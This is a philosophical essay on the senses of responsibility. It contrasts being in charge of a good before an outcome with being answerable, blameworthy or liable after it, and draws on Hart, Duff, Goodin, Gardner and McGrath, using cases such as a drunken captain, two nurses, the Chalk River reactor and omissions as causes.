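# Being put in charge and being to blame: responsibility before and after an outcome

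## What "responsible" can mean

Responsibility, in ethics and in law, is a relation between a person and something that the person has to look after, has done or has failed to prevent. A parent who is responsible for a child's health has the task of looking after it. When people say that a burglar is responsible for a burglary, they mean that he committed it, and they usually have blame or punishment in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* traces the noun to the late eighteenth century, when writers on representative government wanted a word for governments that answer to the people. In the twentieth century, philosophers turned instead to whether anyone can be responsible for an action if every action has prior causes.

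"Responsible" has several senses, so two people who argue over who was responsible for an accident may not disagree. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, complains that much of the older legal and moral literature confused these senses, and that writers sometimes mixed them even within their own work.

### Hart's captain

The usual starting point is a short story in a 1967 essay by the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, reprinted the next year in his book *Punishment and Responsibility*. A sea captain gets drunk every night of his last voyage, and the ship is lost with everyone aboard. People say he was insane, but the doctors disagree. He blames the winter storms. A criminal court convicts him of negligent conduct, and a civil court holds him liable for the lost lives and property. The story uses "responsible" or a related word nine times, and Hart sorted these uses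 into four senses: role, cause, liability and capacity.

The role sense comes first. As captain, the man "was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew". On Hart's account, the duties that go with a distinctive place in a social organization are the responsibilities of whoever holds it. Hart used "role" loosely. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role-responsibility, although neither holds an office. He also saw that some duties are too small to be called responsibilities, such as a soldier's duty to pick up one piece of litter when his officer tells him to. Hart guessed, without much confidence, that responsibilities are the more complex or extensive duties, which call for care or attention over a long period. Boxer (2014), in *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'*, a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart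 on Responsibility*, agrees and concludes that if prolonged care is the mark of a responsibility, every normal adult has at least one, for her own actions and character, whether or not she has a job or an office.

In the story, the captain is "responsible for the loss of the ship" in the causal sense, meaning that he brought the loss about. He used the word in the same sense when he insisted that the storms were responsible, since a storm can sink a ship but has no duties and cannot deserve punishment. As Talbert (2016) points out in *Moral Responsibility*, the captain and his accusers could both be right about the cause. Perhaps a sober captain would have brought the ship through the storms, and perhaps a drunken one would have come to no harm in better weather. Talbert also shows that causing harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. A two-year-old who drops her brother's phone has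 broken it, but it would be very unreasonable for him to blame her as he might blame a seventeen-year-old who smashed it out of spite.

Hart noticed a grammatical clue to the causal sense, as Boxer's chapter in Pulman explains. When we say that a living person *was* responsible for an outcome, we mean that she caused it, whereas saying that she *is* responsible means that she is now open to blame or some penalty. The clue fails for the dead, because we use the past tense for both senses.

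In his last sentence, Hart uses the present tense to mark the liability sense when he writes that the captain "is morally responsible for the deaths of many women and children". The two courts' findings also concern responsibility in this sense. Roughly, a person responsible in this sense is open to punishment, a claim for damages or blame. Hart's considered view was a little narrower. As Gardner reports it, a person is responsible in this sense when he meets some of the conditions for punishment or blame, mainly the psychological ones, and the speaker takes it for granted that he meets the rest. Strictly, then, Hart's "morally responsible" does not mean "blameworthy", although some people use the two interchangeably.

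The doctors used "responsible" in the capacity sense when they considered the captain "responsible for his actions". They were giving an opinion about his mind, and would have had no reason to change it if the ship had reached port safely. Hart listed the capacities as understanding, reasoning and control of conduct. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) reduces them to the cognitive capacity to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and the volitional capacity to direct one's own behaviour. A person can have more or less of either, which is why lawyers can speak of "diminished" responsibility.

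Two of the nine uses fit less easily: the captain behaved "irresponsibly", and he was not "a responsible person". Hart put these under role, on the ground that a responsible person is one who takes his duties seriously. Boxer makes a good argument for giving them their own heading. Someone who lacks a role-responsibility for something is not responsible for it, whereas someone who lacks the virtue is *ir*responsible, and only a person with duties can be irresponsible about them. Vincent (2011), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six concepts, and Hart's American contemporary Joel Feinberg had ten or eleven senses. Most of these extra distinctions matter less than the simpler one between responsibility before and after an outcome.

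### Before and after the event

In *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff distinguishes *prospective* from *retrospective* responsibilities. A person's prospective responsibilities, which she has "before the event", are the matters it is up to her to attend to as a friend, parent, teacher or citizen. Her retrospective responsibilities, which she has "after the event", are for what she has already done or failed to do. "What is she responsible for?" can refer to either. A new colleague who asks this about the ward sister probably wants to know her duties, while an investigator who asks it the week after an accident probably wants to know what she did.

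Prospective responsibility is often divided among people. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the doctor is responsible for prescribing the right drugs and the patient for taking them correctly. A country can have prospective responsibility too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* observes that someone who says the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine means that it ought to do so. Someone who says this isn't accusing the United States of anything.

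One kind of prospective responsibility can be called *charge*. A person has charge of some good, such as a patient's health, a child's upbringing or the safety of a ship, when she is responsible for looking after it and seeing that it fares well. Hart's captain had charge of his passengers and crew from the moment he took command. Other prospective responsibilities are narrower. An offender whom a court has fined has a responsibility to pay, which Duff counts as prospective even though it arises from a past crime. But the offender has nobody's welfare in his care, and his responsibility ends once he has paid.

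Of Hart's senses of responsibility, role-responsibility looks forward, while causal responsibility and liability, as the story uses them, look back. Capacity is needed for both, since a person must have it to carry out a duty and to account for it later. Duff illustrates this with the criminal trial. The defendant must have been able to respond to reasons at the time of the alleged crime, and he must also be able to understand and answer the accusation in court. Someone who was sane when he committed a crime may have become too ill to stand trial for it.

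### Three kinds of retrospective responsibility

Hart's liability sense covers too many ideas to treat as one. The legal scholar Peter Cane divides it into attribution, accountability and liability. For moral questions about blame, the useful division is between answerability, blameworthiness and liability.

*Answerability* is owing others an explanation of what happened. The explanation may clear the person who gives it. Suppose a teacher arrives twenty minutes late for her class because she stopped to help an injured cyclist. She owes the head teacher an explanation, but once she gives it, nobody has grounds to criticize her or dock her pay. She was answerable without being blameworthy or liable. Her explanation is a justification, because stopping was the right thing to do. If she had also forgotten to telephone the school, and explained that the sight of the accident had shaken her badly,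 she would be offering an excuse. According to Gardner, someone who offers a justification gives good reasons for the act itself, while someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was not justified and gives good reasons for the fear, anger or confusion that led to it. Either way, the teacher accepts that her lateness is something for her to explain. By contrast, a man accused of burglary who offers an alibi is, as Duff remarks, answering the charge while denying that he has any burglary to answer for.

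Duff holds that responsibility consists in answerability, and that a person can admit to being answerable while denying blame and liability. Gardner is sympathetic, and quotes the philosopher J.R. Lucas, who thought traditional accounts of responsibility were too preoccupied with blame. Lucas believed that in ordinary life, people who ask "Why did you do it?" are more often trying to understand than to condemn. That may be optimistic, but a person can ask the question before deciding whether anyone did wrong.

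*Liability* is being subject to a burden, such as payment, punishment or loss of office, because of an outcome. Gardner's example is an insurer that has to pay for storm damage to a house because it agreed to. The insurer is neither blameworthy nor answerable, since it did nothing wrong and has no conduct to explain, but it is still liable in this broad sense. Gardner would not class its burden with those that follow from wrongdoing, because no one broke a rule. People can easily create liability by contract or abolish it by passing a law, but Gardner argues that neither a contract nor a law can create or abolish a person's ability to explain herself.

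*Blameworthiness* is deserving moral criticism for a wrong or a lapse, with no sufficient justification or excuse. It is harder to find alone, because a person who has done wrong usually owes somebody an explanation. The closest clear case is a diplomat posted abroad who drives drunk there and injures a pedestrian. He deserves as much blame as any other drunk driver, but if he has immunity, the local courts cannot call him to answer or punish him. Duff lists diplomatic immunity among the bars to trial that do not affect guilt. The diplomat surely still owes the pedestrian an explanation, so he is answerable to the pedestrian, though not to the court.

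### Responsible to whom, for what

The diplomat's case is awkward only if we take "answerable" to describe a person without reference to anyone else. Duff treats responsibility as a three-place relation, in which a subject is responsible *to* somebody *for* something. A statement that leaves out either of the last two is incomplete, just as "she owes" is incomplete without how much and to whom. This excludes the causal sense of "responsible", because a gale may be responsible for the damage to a roof but is not responsible to anyone.

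The second and third places constrain each other. In Duff's example, a university teacher is responsible to her students and colleagues for how she teaches and for the philosophical views she defends, but not for her religion or politics unless these affect her academic work. If she belongs to a religious community, she might have to answer to her priest and fellow believers for her private thoughts. What she must answer for depends on who is asking and what their relationship to her entitles them to ask about.

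The form fits responsibility before the event as well as after it. Under English law parents are responsible for their children's attendance at school. A parent first has the task of getting her child to school, and if the child plays truant, she may have to answer for it in court and may be convicted. Duff holds that in a liberal democracy a defendant answers, through the court, to her fellow citizens, since the law is theirs. A person may also be responsible only to herself, when no one else has the right to call her to account and she answers only to her conscience. Duff allows for this, although he thinks it makes sense only against the background of a shared practice.

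### Two nurses

In the next two cases, none of the facts are in doubt. Two nurses work the same night shift on a surgical ward, each looking after one patient who had an operation that afternoon. The first nurse makes every check on time, gives the right drugs in the right doses and writes down what she finds. Her patient dies that night of a clot that nobody on the ward could have foreseen.

The second nurse is careless. She sleeps through three of her checks and fills in the chart afterwards with made-up figures. Nothing goes wrong, and her patient recovers.

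The dead patient's family want to know what happened that night, and the other family have no questions. Asking who was responsible can mean asking who was in charge or who is to blame.

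## Having charge of a good

Each nurse had charge of one patient that night, and the nurse who slept had charge of hers just as much as the nurse who stayed awake. The work included fixed tasks, such as hourly checks of pulse and blood pressure. A surgeon who hands a patient over to a nurse wants these checks only to help the patient come safely through the night, and nobody could list beforehand everything the patient's safety might require.

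### Seeing to it

Goodin (1995), in *Responsibilities*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, gives duties and responsibilities the same form: "A ought to see to it that X". In a duty, X is an act that A himself performs or refrains from, such as paying a fine or not opening a letter. In a responsibility, X is a state of affairs, and its description leaves open what A is to do about it. Goodin's example is a dog called Fido who needs his dinner. It does not matter whether A feeds Fido, B feeds him, or Fido finds something in the neighbours' garbage, as long as Fido eats.

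But A cannot leave Fido's dinner to luck. Goodin says that A sees to it that X only if he satisfies himself that something is under way that will bring X about, checks on it from time to time, and changes or replaces it if it no longer seems likely to succeed. An owner who never wonders whether Fido is hungry has not discharged his responsibility, even if the dog is well fed. Goodin regards this irresponsibility as a much graver fault than failing to get the result. The second nurse was irresponsible in this sense because, although her patient recovered, she had no part in seeing to it.

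Since X does not mention A's acts, A has some discretion. Sometimes only one act will do. If only one drug can stop a patient's bleeding, her nurse has to give it, and for the moment the responsibility amounts to a duty. That duty depends on the circumstances, so if a doctor shows the nurse another way to stop the bleeding, the nurse no longer has to give the drug, and nobody could accuse her of shirking for having looked for an alternative. But if a witness under a court order to appear in person spends the week looking for alternatives, he is trying to get out of his duty.

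Goodin also thinks that a person either performs a duty or fails to, but can discharge a responsibility more or less completely. Some responsibilities have a fixed target, such as a child's having enough to eat, while others have a target that nobody can fully reach. A police chief can never make a city perfectly safe, but on Goodin's view it still makes sense to put her in charge of its safety and ask how close she came. This contrast between duties and responsibilities may be too neat, since a man who owes £100 and pays £90 has surely done something towards his duty. But the difference between acts and results does not depend on it.

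Goodin, a utilitarian, offers responsibility for results as the utilitarian counterpart to duty. Writers with other views of ethics can use the idea too. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, holds that parents have a responsibility to make sure their children actually eat, not merely to try to feed them.

### The parts of a charge

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel adds a third term to Goodin's formula. A is responsible for X to B, in the forward-looking sense, when A *owes it to B* to see to it that X. Jonker, in *In Defense of Directed Duties*, illustrates owing something to a particular person with a promise to help Stephanie move house. Someone who breaks this promise does wrong and also wrongs Stephanie, who can complain of it in a way that her neighbours cannot.

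Van de Poel lets X be a task, an action, an outcome or a whole area of authority, but for a charge X has to be narrower. A person has charge of a good when she owes it to someone to see that the good fares well, within a certain scope and with some discretion over how to do so.

A babysitter's evening has all five. The good is the child's safety and comfort, and the babysitter is the person entrusted with it. She owes its care to the child and to the parents, who are counting on her. The scope is one child in one house until about eleven o'clock, so she is not responsible for whether he is behind with his reading. She can decide, within this scope, whether he has a second bedtime story or whether a cough is bad enough to call the doctor, but not whether to cut his hair.

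A person in charge of the good of someone or something may owe that care to someone else. A conservator owes the care of a painting to the museum or the public, since nobody can owe a painting anything. A person can also owe care to several parties at once. Adams thinks that parents are responsible for their children's upbringing both to the children and to the wider community, which has an interest in its future citizens. When these claims conflict, the parent has a harder job than the formula suggests, since she has to satisfy more than one B.

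Discretion can be wide or narrow. Adams describes a fictional building contractor, Ed, who agrees to complete a college dormitory by 15 August. Ed has to follow the architect's specifications, but he chooses the subcontractors, orders the materials and schedules the deliveries. Adams says the college has put him "in charge of" the project. A subcontractor who installs the plumbing has charge only of the plumbing and cannot see to it that the whole building is ready on time. A person with no discretion has only a duty, like Hart's soldier, who is told to pick up one piece of litter and does not have charge of the parade ground.

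### Duties and the reasons behind them

Gardner (2016), in *The Negligence Standard*, draws the line between duties and responsibilities in another place. He tells one duty from another by the acts they require, and one responsibility from another by the reasons behind those acts. Suppose a clerk has to turn off the office lights when the last person leaves. If he forgets, he has to go back and turn them off later. He has had two duties, since going back is a different act from turning off the lights on the way out. But the same reasons lie behind both, perhaps the electricity bill and the risk of fire, and so Gardner counts a single responsibility for the lights. (Gardner goes on to argue that responsibility before and after an event is also one thing, but a person can accept his point about reasons without accepting that.)

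Gardner's test and Goodin's usually give the same answer, but they can differ when two people look after the same thing. Suppose a factory's accountant and its safety officer are both responsible for keeping the boiler in good order, the accountant because a new one is expensive and the safety officer because boilers can explode. If X is "the boiler is in good order", Goodin's formula gives them the same responsibility. On Gardner's view their responsibilities differ even though they look after the same boiler, because the accountant has charge of the firm's money and the safety officer has charge of the workers' lives. This makes it easier to understand why they quarrel about whether to stop work for a day and inspect it.

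The reasons also help settle the scope. Gardner allows them to be open-ended, so the clerk may be responsible for whatever reasons turn out to bear on when the lights should go off. If a colleague has fallen asleep at her desk, or a cleaner is still on the stairs, a sensible clerk leaves the lights on. He is acting within his charge even though nobody mentioned such cases when they gave him the job.

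Gardner uses the same distinction to answer the objection that nobody else can take over the responsibility for a promise, because only the person who made it can keep it. He replies that nobody else can take over the duty, but another person can still have the job of reminding the promisor, or of clearing up afterwards if he breaks his word.

### What people can assign

Responsibility for the lights is an example of what Gardner calls *assignable* responsibility. People can take it on by agreeing to it, give it to others if they have the authority, and sometimes hand it back. They need to divide responsibilities this way because nobody can attend to everything. In Gardner's view, every valid reason is in the end some concern of everyone's. Even if only you can keep your promise, I may be able to help. But a person who tried to weigh every such reason evenly would generally do worse than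 one who concentrated on a few. Her assignable responsibilities are the reasons that are especially her business and that other people can mostly leave to her.

*Basic* responsibility is a person's ability and tendency to have reasons for what she does and to explain herself by them. It does not require her to be wise or good, so someone who kicks his neighbour's dog for a foolish reason is still basically responsible for the kick. Very young children do not yet have this ability, and people with advanced dementia may have lost it. A person can also have it for some acts but not others. Gardner imagines having a severe obsessive-compulsive disorder that makes him wash his hands every few minutes. He might not be basically responsible for the washing, but he would be for forgetting the groceries if the disorder had nothing to do with that.

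No one can assign basic responsibility. A therapist may be able to restore it by treating the disorder, but a court order cannot restore it. At most, a court can treat someone as basically responsible, just as it can treat a missing man as dead, and in both cases it may be wrong about the facts. Normally a person needs basic responsibility for a thing before others can properly make it her assignable responsibility. Gardner mentions exceptions, such as a person who agrees to be treated as if she had the ability, but he thinks that even then the assignment depends on a pretence that she has it.

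A charge is a responsibility that can be assigned, so people can argue about who ought to have it and can sometimes move it to someone who would do better. For example, they can ask whether one nurse should take both patients and the other should go home to bed. People can't argue in the same way about who ought to have the ability to explain themselves, though it would be better if everyone had it.

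### Wanting opposite things

People who have charge of different goods may want different things without any of them being at fault. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas asked in the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, q. 19, a. 10) whether a good human will must always want the same thing God wants. His example is a thief who faces execution. The judge wants the thief to die, because he has care of the common good and the sentence is just. The thief's wife wants him to live, because her concern is the good of her family. Aquinas held that both have a good will. A reader who thinks nobody should die for theft can substitute a long prison sentence without weakening the example.

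Aquinas added that it is right to want a particular good only if one refers it to the common good as an end. Presumably the wife can weep, plead and hire the best advocate in town, but she cannot bribe the judge. Aquinas also held that deciding the sentence is the judge's task, not hers. But when she wants her husband spared, she is not making a mistake about justice that someone ought to correct.

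*Balancing, Shielding, Filtering* (Russell, 2025) describes a modern case from Canada in detail. On 18 November 2007 a nuclear reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, shut down for routine maintenance. Inspectors learned that its cooling pumps lacked emergency generators that could withstand an earthquake, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission decided to keep the reactor closed until the operators had installed them. But the reactor was one of a handful in the world that produced medical isotopes, and hospitals soon began to run short of material for scans and cancer treatment. Ministers pressed Linda Keen, the commission's president, to let the reactor reopen. She refused, saying that the commission had charge of nuclear safety and had no authority to take the isotopes into account.

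Parliament then passed an emergency law, with a unanimous vote in the House of Commons, to restart the reactor before the work was finished. Keen had estimated the chance of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times what international standards allow. She still thought Parliament had every right to overrule her, because weighing safety against the need for isotopes was its job. But she objected to the private pressure from ministers. She lost her post soon afterwards, and the minister of natural resources, Gary Lunn, said she had not carried out the responsibilities of her role.

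Russell sides with Keen, even assuming that Parliament weighed the risks correctly. He compares three accounts of how a role affects its holder's reasons. On the *balancing* model, a role adds some reasons to those a person already has, and she must act on the strongest reasons overall. If so, Keen should have reopened the reactor herself. On the *shielding* model, a legitimate role has its own moral code, and nothing outside that code bears on what the holder should do. This clears Keen, but it would also clear anyone else who kept to the rules of a legitimate job, however unpleasant the job.

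Russell prefers a *filtering* model, in which the rules of a role exclude some reasons and leave the rest in place. He adapts it from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined a soldier, Jeremy, ordered to seize a tradesman's van. Jeremy may suspect that the order is bad and still obey it, because a subordinate has a reason not to act on his own opinion of what would be best. But he should refuse an order to torture the tradesman, because his reason for obeying orders does not exclude the wrongness of torture. Similarly, Keen had to leave the isotopes out of her official decision, but she would have had no excuse for lying about the generators.

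The filtering model therefore leaves room for criticism from outside the role. Critics may appeal to reasons that the role never excluded, like those against torture, or they may object to how a person used the discretion the role gave her. Russell discusses Nick Naylor, the tobacco lobbyist in the film *Thank You for Smoking*, whose job permits him to ignore the harm that cigarettes do but does not always require him to. Russell thinks that Naylor is within his rights but that people may still condemn him, because he could have done the job differently. Anyone with a charge is open to this kind of criticism, since a charge always comes with some discretion. She may be able to answer a complaint about the end she was pursuing by saying "It was my job", but that is a poor answer to a complaint about a choice the job left to her.

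The weakness in Russell's defence of Keen is that it depends on Parliament. She could set the isotopes aside because elected politicians were ready to consider them, and Russell grants that the case might look different if lawmakers had been unable to act quickly. He also discusses two American lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, who had no one to rely on in this way. In 1973 their client, Robert Garrow, told them where he had hidden the bodies of two teenagers. They kept this secret for months while the teenagers' parents searched, and some of them appealed to Armani directly. Russell is inclined to think that the lawyers had to keep the secret, but he calls it a hard case. It is hard partly because the lawyers had charge of their client's defence and nobody else knew enough to look after the parents' interests. A person with a limited charge can more easily leave other goods alone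 when somebody else is looking after them.

### How a person comes to have a charge

The clearest way to take charge of a good is to promise. Ed took charge of the dormitory by signing a contract, but Adams notes that the college also had to accept him. A builder who wandered onto the site could not put himself in charge by announcing that he would finish the dormitory. Adams also points out that people often have to plan around a result. In his view, "I'll do the best I can" is at most half a promise, since the speaker is warning the other person not to rely on it too heavily. Someone who promises the result invites the other person to count on it. Making such a promise is foolish when the odds are bad, but much cooperation would be impossible if nobody ever did.

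Someone with authority can also put a person in charge of a good, as when a ward sister assigns patients to each nurse. Most appointments include some consent, though usually to the job as a whole. A nurse who agreed to work at the hospital may never have agreed to look after Mr Jones, and may even have asked for a different patient. He is still in her charge as long as she holds the job and the ward sister has the authority to decide.

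People also take on a charge by doing something dangerous. Adams gives the example of drivers, who have a responsibility to avoid accidents whether or not they ever said they accepted it. Drivers have at least chosen to drive, but a parent may not have chosen to become one. Gardner observes that people do not normally ask whether a parent agreed to be responsible for her child. Questions about assigning that responsibility come up when she thinks of leaving the child with his grandmother for the weekend, or when someone proposes adoption. Until then, the child is in her charge because he is her child and depends on her. Adams points out that babies remind adults of their responsibilities by crying, before they understand what a responsibility is.

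Finally, a person can have a charge because nobody else is there. The last person to leave an office may be responsible for the lights, Gardner says, because nobody was there to assign the job. Similarly, a hiker who finds a stranger unconscious on an empty path has to keep him warm and get help. If she were one of six hikers, they could share the tasks, and she might only have to run for a telephone. Her charge ends when the ambulance crew takes over, and it does not include paying for the man's recovery.

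Goodin (1988), in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?*, argues that special responsibilities are ways of dividing up general duties. Everyone has some duty to help people in need, and it often works better to assign particular people to particular helpers. On this view, a special responsibility gets its moral force entirely from the general duty, so general considerations can override it.

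This fits the hiker very well, since anyone should help an unconscious stranger and she is the only one who can. It fits parents less well. Adams thinks parents must ensure, among other things, that their children are "loved and secure in their closest personal relations". A rota of competent strangers could keep a child fed and clothed, but it is hard to see how they could give him this. A follower of Goodin might reply that children need lasting attachments, so each child should be assigned to particular adults. That explains why every child should have someone, but it explains less well why a father should be devoted to this child rather than the one in the next cot, who needs someone just as much.

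### The enslaved caregiver

Adams briefly raises a case that anyone who thinks a charge requires consent has to address. In several slave societies, owners made enslaved people look after the owners' children. The caregiver did not agree to this, and her enslavement was one of the worst injustices there can be. Adams thinks her responsibility to and for the child may well still be morally compelling, because the child needs care and depends on her personally, and injustice between the adults does not change that. He tries to imagine himself in her place, and thinks he might dishonour his own humanity as well as the child's if he did not hold himself responsible for protecting the child.

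Even if the woman has a responsibility, it does not follow that the owner was entitled to give it to her, or that she has no right to complain. Van de Poel's formula includes the person to whom the care is owed, and here that person is the child, not the owner. The owner had no right to her labour, so he had no authority to assign the charge. If the charge binds her, it does so because the child depends on her. The owner has wronged her a second time by using her conscience to get work from her that he could not rightly demand.

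A defender of consent could still object that the woman has only the duty anyone would have towards a small child in danger. Perhaps she must pull him out of the fire, but she need not sit up with him when he has a fever. The objection is partly right, because it would be wrong to demand of her everything we demand of a parent. But it seems to understate the child's need for her, since he may know no other adult who comforts him. If he wakes with a fever and calls for her, she has more reason to go to him than a passing stranger would, although both would have to save him from the fire.

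How far her charge extends is a separate question. Suppose she has a chance to escape, and other adults in the house will look after the child. He will miss her, but it is very hard to believe that she owes it to him to remain a slave. Adams speaks only of protecting the child's well-being, and says only that the responsibility *may well* be compelling. His case supports the claim that someone can have a charge without consenting to it, because dependence can sometimes create one. It does not support the further claim that whoever happens to be doing the caring must continue at any sacrifice to herself.

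### Authority or ability

The hiker and the caregiver have no authority over anybody, and what they have charge of depends on what they can do for someone in need. Peter Cane argues that the responsibilities of public, institutional roles rest instead on authority and power, not on the physical and mental capacities of the people who hold them. Suppose a tireless minister of health is succeeded by one who is often ill. If the law gives the office the same powers throughout, both ministers have the same hospitals to look after, and the second cannot claim a smaller share because she has less energy. Cane remarks that doing one's personal best may not be enough.

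Philosophers who write about responsibility more often begin with the person. Hart's capacity sense of the word concerns a person's mind, and Gardner's basic responsibility is also a capacity. Someone who takes this approach will naturally ask first whether the minister can respond to reasons, and only then what her job is. Cane thinks starting this way makes it hard to see what is distinctive about offices. A retired surgeon may understand a country's hospitals far better than the minister does and still not have charge of them, because nobody becomes responsible for hospitals by being good at thinking about them.

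Cane is right that authority determines the content of an official charge. The laws that set up a minister's office specify what is in her care, whatever her abilities. But authority alone does not settle whether she is responsible for it. Suppose the minister has a severe stroke and can no longer follow a conversation. She still holds the office until someone removes her, and her signature may still be valid. Yet it would be odd to say that she owes it to patients to make sure the hospitals run well when she cannot understand what a hospital is. The office still has its responsibilities, but she cannot carry them out, so someone else needs to take them on quickly.

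The two approaches answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Authority determines what the holder of an office has to look after, and capacity determines whether a particular person is fit to hold it. Cane's claim is also limited to public, institutional roles and shouldn't be extended to every charge. Nobody appointed the hiker, for example, but being the only person who can help is enough to give her a charge.

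### When an assignment fails

People can say that someone is in charge when she isn't. As Adams puts it, responsibilities are not morally compelling "just because we say they are". Gardner makes a related point about the law, which claims the authority to assign responsibilities but does not always have it. Some failed assignments are easy to recognize. The person assigning the task may have no right to do so, as when a customer in a shop tells another to watch his dog and walks off before she can answer. The task may be one that nobody should do. A burglar who puts his nephew in charge of the getaway car does not give him a moral responsibility to keep the engine running. Or the person given the task may lack basic responsibility, like a three-year-old whose mother tells him to look after the shopping.

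A harder case is a person who has the job but not the means to do it. Suppose a head teacher puts the school caretaker in charge of fire safety, but the caretaker has no keys to the kitchen, no budget, and no power to close a classroom. He discovers that the kitchen wiring is dangerous, and the head teacher tells him there is no money to replace it this year. Is the caretaker still in charge of fire safety?

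Many philosophers hold that people cannot be responsible for what is beyond their control. Van de Poel and Sand, who discuss the unknown risks of new technology, suggest asking what kind of control each kind of responsibility needs, since blameworthiness and forward-looking responsibility may need different kinds. Gardner is sceptical of the principle that "ought" implies "can". He thinks life would be less awkward if people could always do what they ought to do, and always knew that it was theirs to do, but he does not believe that this is the case. On his view, a lack of means need not cancel a responsibility, but it may show that the assignment is unfair and that whoever made it needs a strong case for it.

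Goodin's account of seeing to it suggests a more exact answer. A person who sees to it that X has to find out whether X is on course, keep checking, and change things if it is not. The caretaker can inspect the corridors and the alarms and learn about the wiring from the electrician, but he cannot make any change that costs money or closes a room. So he has charge of less than the head teacher said. He must check and repair what he can, and tell the head teacher plainly about the rest. A person can also discharge a responsibility to a degree, so a caretaker who has too little money for every repair still has to make the best use of what he has. But where he has no influence at all, as with the wiring once he has reported it and asked for help, it is hard to see what "in charge" could mean.

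An assignment without the means to carry it out fails only to the extent that its holder could not reasonably have obtained them. A person who lacks the means through her own doing is still in charge, so a caretaker who has lost his keys has to look for them or ask for new ones. A person may also be able to get the means by asking. If the head teacher would have found the money after one firm letter, the caretaker who never wrote it had more power than he used.

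When an assignment fails, the good still needs somebody to look after it, and often the person who tried to hand it over still has charge of it. If parents go out for the evening and leave a five-year-old to look after the baby, the baby is still in the parents' charge. The head teacher, who is responsible for the pupils' safety, can pass on much of the daily work to the caretaker, but not responsibility for a danger that only she has the power to remove. Even when she gives him everything he needs, she has to check from time to time that he is doing the job.

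## Why a failure to act by the person in charge counts as a cause

Suppose the caretaker now has his keys and a proper budget, but he stops testing the fire alarms. A fire starts in the kitchen while he is at home asleep, no alarm sounds, and half the school burns down. Most people would say that his failure to test the alarms was one cause of the damage. The postman did not test them either, and the damage would have been much smaller if he had, but nobody would call his failure a cause. The caretaker was put in charge long before the fire, and that affects what people later count as a cause of the damage.

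### The absent steersman

Aristotle gives an early example in *Physics* II.3, where he discusses how one thing can have opposite effects. A pilot's presence keeps a ship safe, and if the ship is lost without him, people attribute the wreck to his absence. The passengers were not at the helm either, but Aristotle does not explain here why nobody attributes the wreck to them.

Aquinas held in the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, q. 6, a. 3) that a person who does nothing is the cause of what follows only if he was able to act and ought to have done so. If a ship sank because nobody steered it, Aquinas would not attribute the sinking to a passenger locked in his cabin, who could not have steered. Nor would he attribute it to a retired captain below deck who could have steered but had not been entrusted with the helm.

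He also allowed that a ship might sink because a man was away from the helm even when we should not attribute the sinking to him. So a harm can depend on someone's absence without being attributable to him. Modern philosophers disagree about whether dependence or attributability, if either, is a fact about causes.

### The gardener and everyone else

Bernstein, in *The Metaphysics of Omissions*, begins with a gardener who fails to water your plant, which dies. It seems obvious that his failure caused its death. The plant would have lived if he had watered it, but it would also have lived if your neighbour had, or a dentist in Peru, so this alone doesn't explain why we single out the gardener. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, discuss this as a version of the *selection problem*, the difficulty of explaining why people pick out one cause from all the conditions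 that a result depended on. Aquinas's requirement that a person be able to act excludes the dentist, who could not have arrived in time, but not a neighbour with a hose who walked past every day.

McGrath (2002) poses a dilemma in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, and both of its conclusions conflict with common sense. If the gardener's omission is a cause because the plant would have lived without it, then so is everyone else's, and there is far more causation by omission than anyone believes. If the other omissions are not causes, it is hard to see how his can be one, because having a job or making a promise does not seem like something that could make a causal difference, so perhaps no omission is ever a cause.

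The philosopher David Lewis thought that if omissions are causes at all, there are a great many of them, and most are not worth mentioning. McGrath replies that people, when asked, sincerely deny that the dentist caused the plant's death by not watering it, rather than just leaving him unmentioned. They don't change their minds when they learn that the plant would have lived if he had watered it. By contrast, someone who denies that Caesar's birth was a cause of his death may change their mind once you trace the steps from one to the other.

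### What is supposed to happen

McGrath's own answer relies on what is *normal*, by which she means what is supposed to happen. She first rejects some simpler answers. An omission can be a cause even if the missing act was not the likeliest way for the plant to survive. Suppose Larry promises to water people's plants because he likes to see them die. A kind neighbour who nearly passed the window was much likelier to save the plant than Larry was, but Larry's failure is still a cause of its death. A moral duty to act would explain Larry's case, but not the case of an alarm clock that makes its owner late by failing to ring, because clocks have no moral duties. Reasonable expectation is not enough either. If Larry faked evidence that a woman called Iris was going to water the plant, it would be reasonable to expect her to, but her not watering it would not be a cause of its death.

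On McGrath's account, an omission causes an event when the missing act would have prevented the event and it would have been normal, by some standard in force at the time, for that act to prevent it. The omission also causes the event's later effects, so if a bug starves because the plant it fed on has died, the gardener's omission caused the bug's death too. The standards can come from promises, the design of a clock, biology or habit. One of her characters, Alan, hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant, though he has promised this to nobody. When he forgets and the plant dies, his forgetting is a cause because it breaks his routine. When standards conflict, McGrath requires the preventing act to be normal by only one of them. Larry's failure to keep his promise was normal for a man who lies all the time, but it still counts as a cause because people are supposed to keep their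 promises.

Being in charge of something sets a standard of this kind. Because it is not limited to fixed tasks, it can make more omissions count as causes than a duty can. If the hose breaks, a gardener in charge of the plants is supposed to find a watering can.

*Causation in the Law*, by Hart and Tony Honoré, contains an earlier theory of the same type. Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law* that they argued courts rely on the causal distinctions people make in ordinary life, particularly the one between necessary factors that count as causes and those that do not. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers identifies their two main principles as abnormality and choice, and argues that recent psychology supports both.

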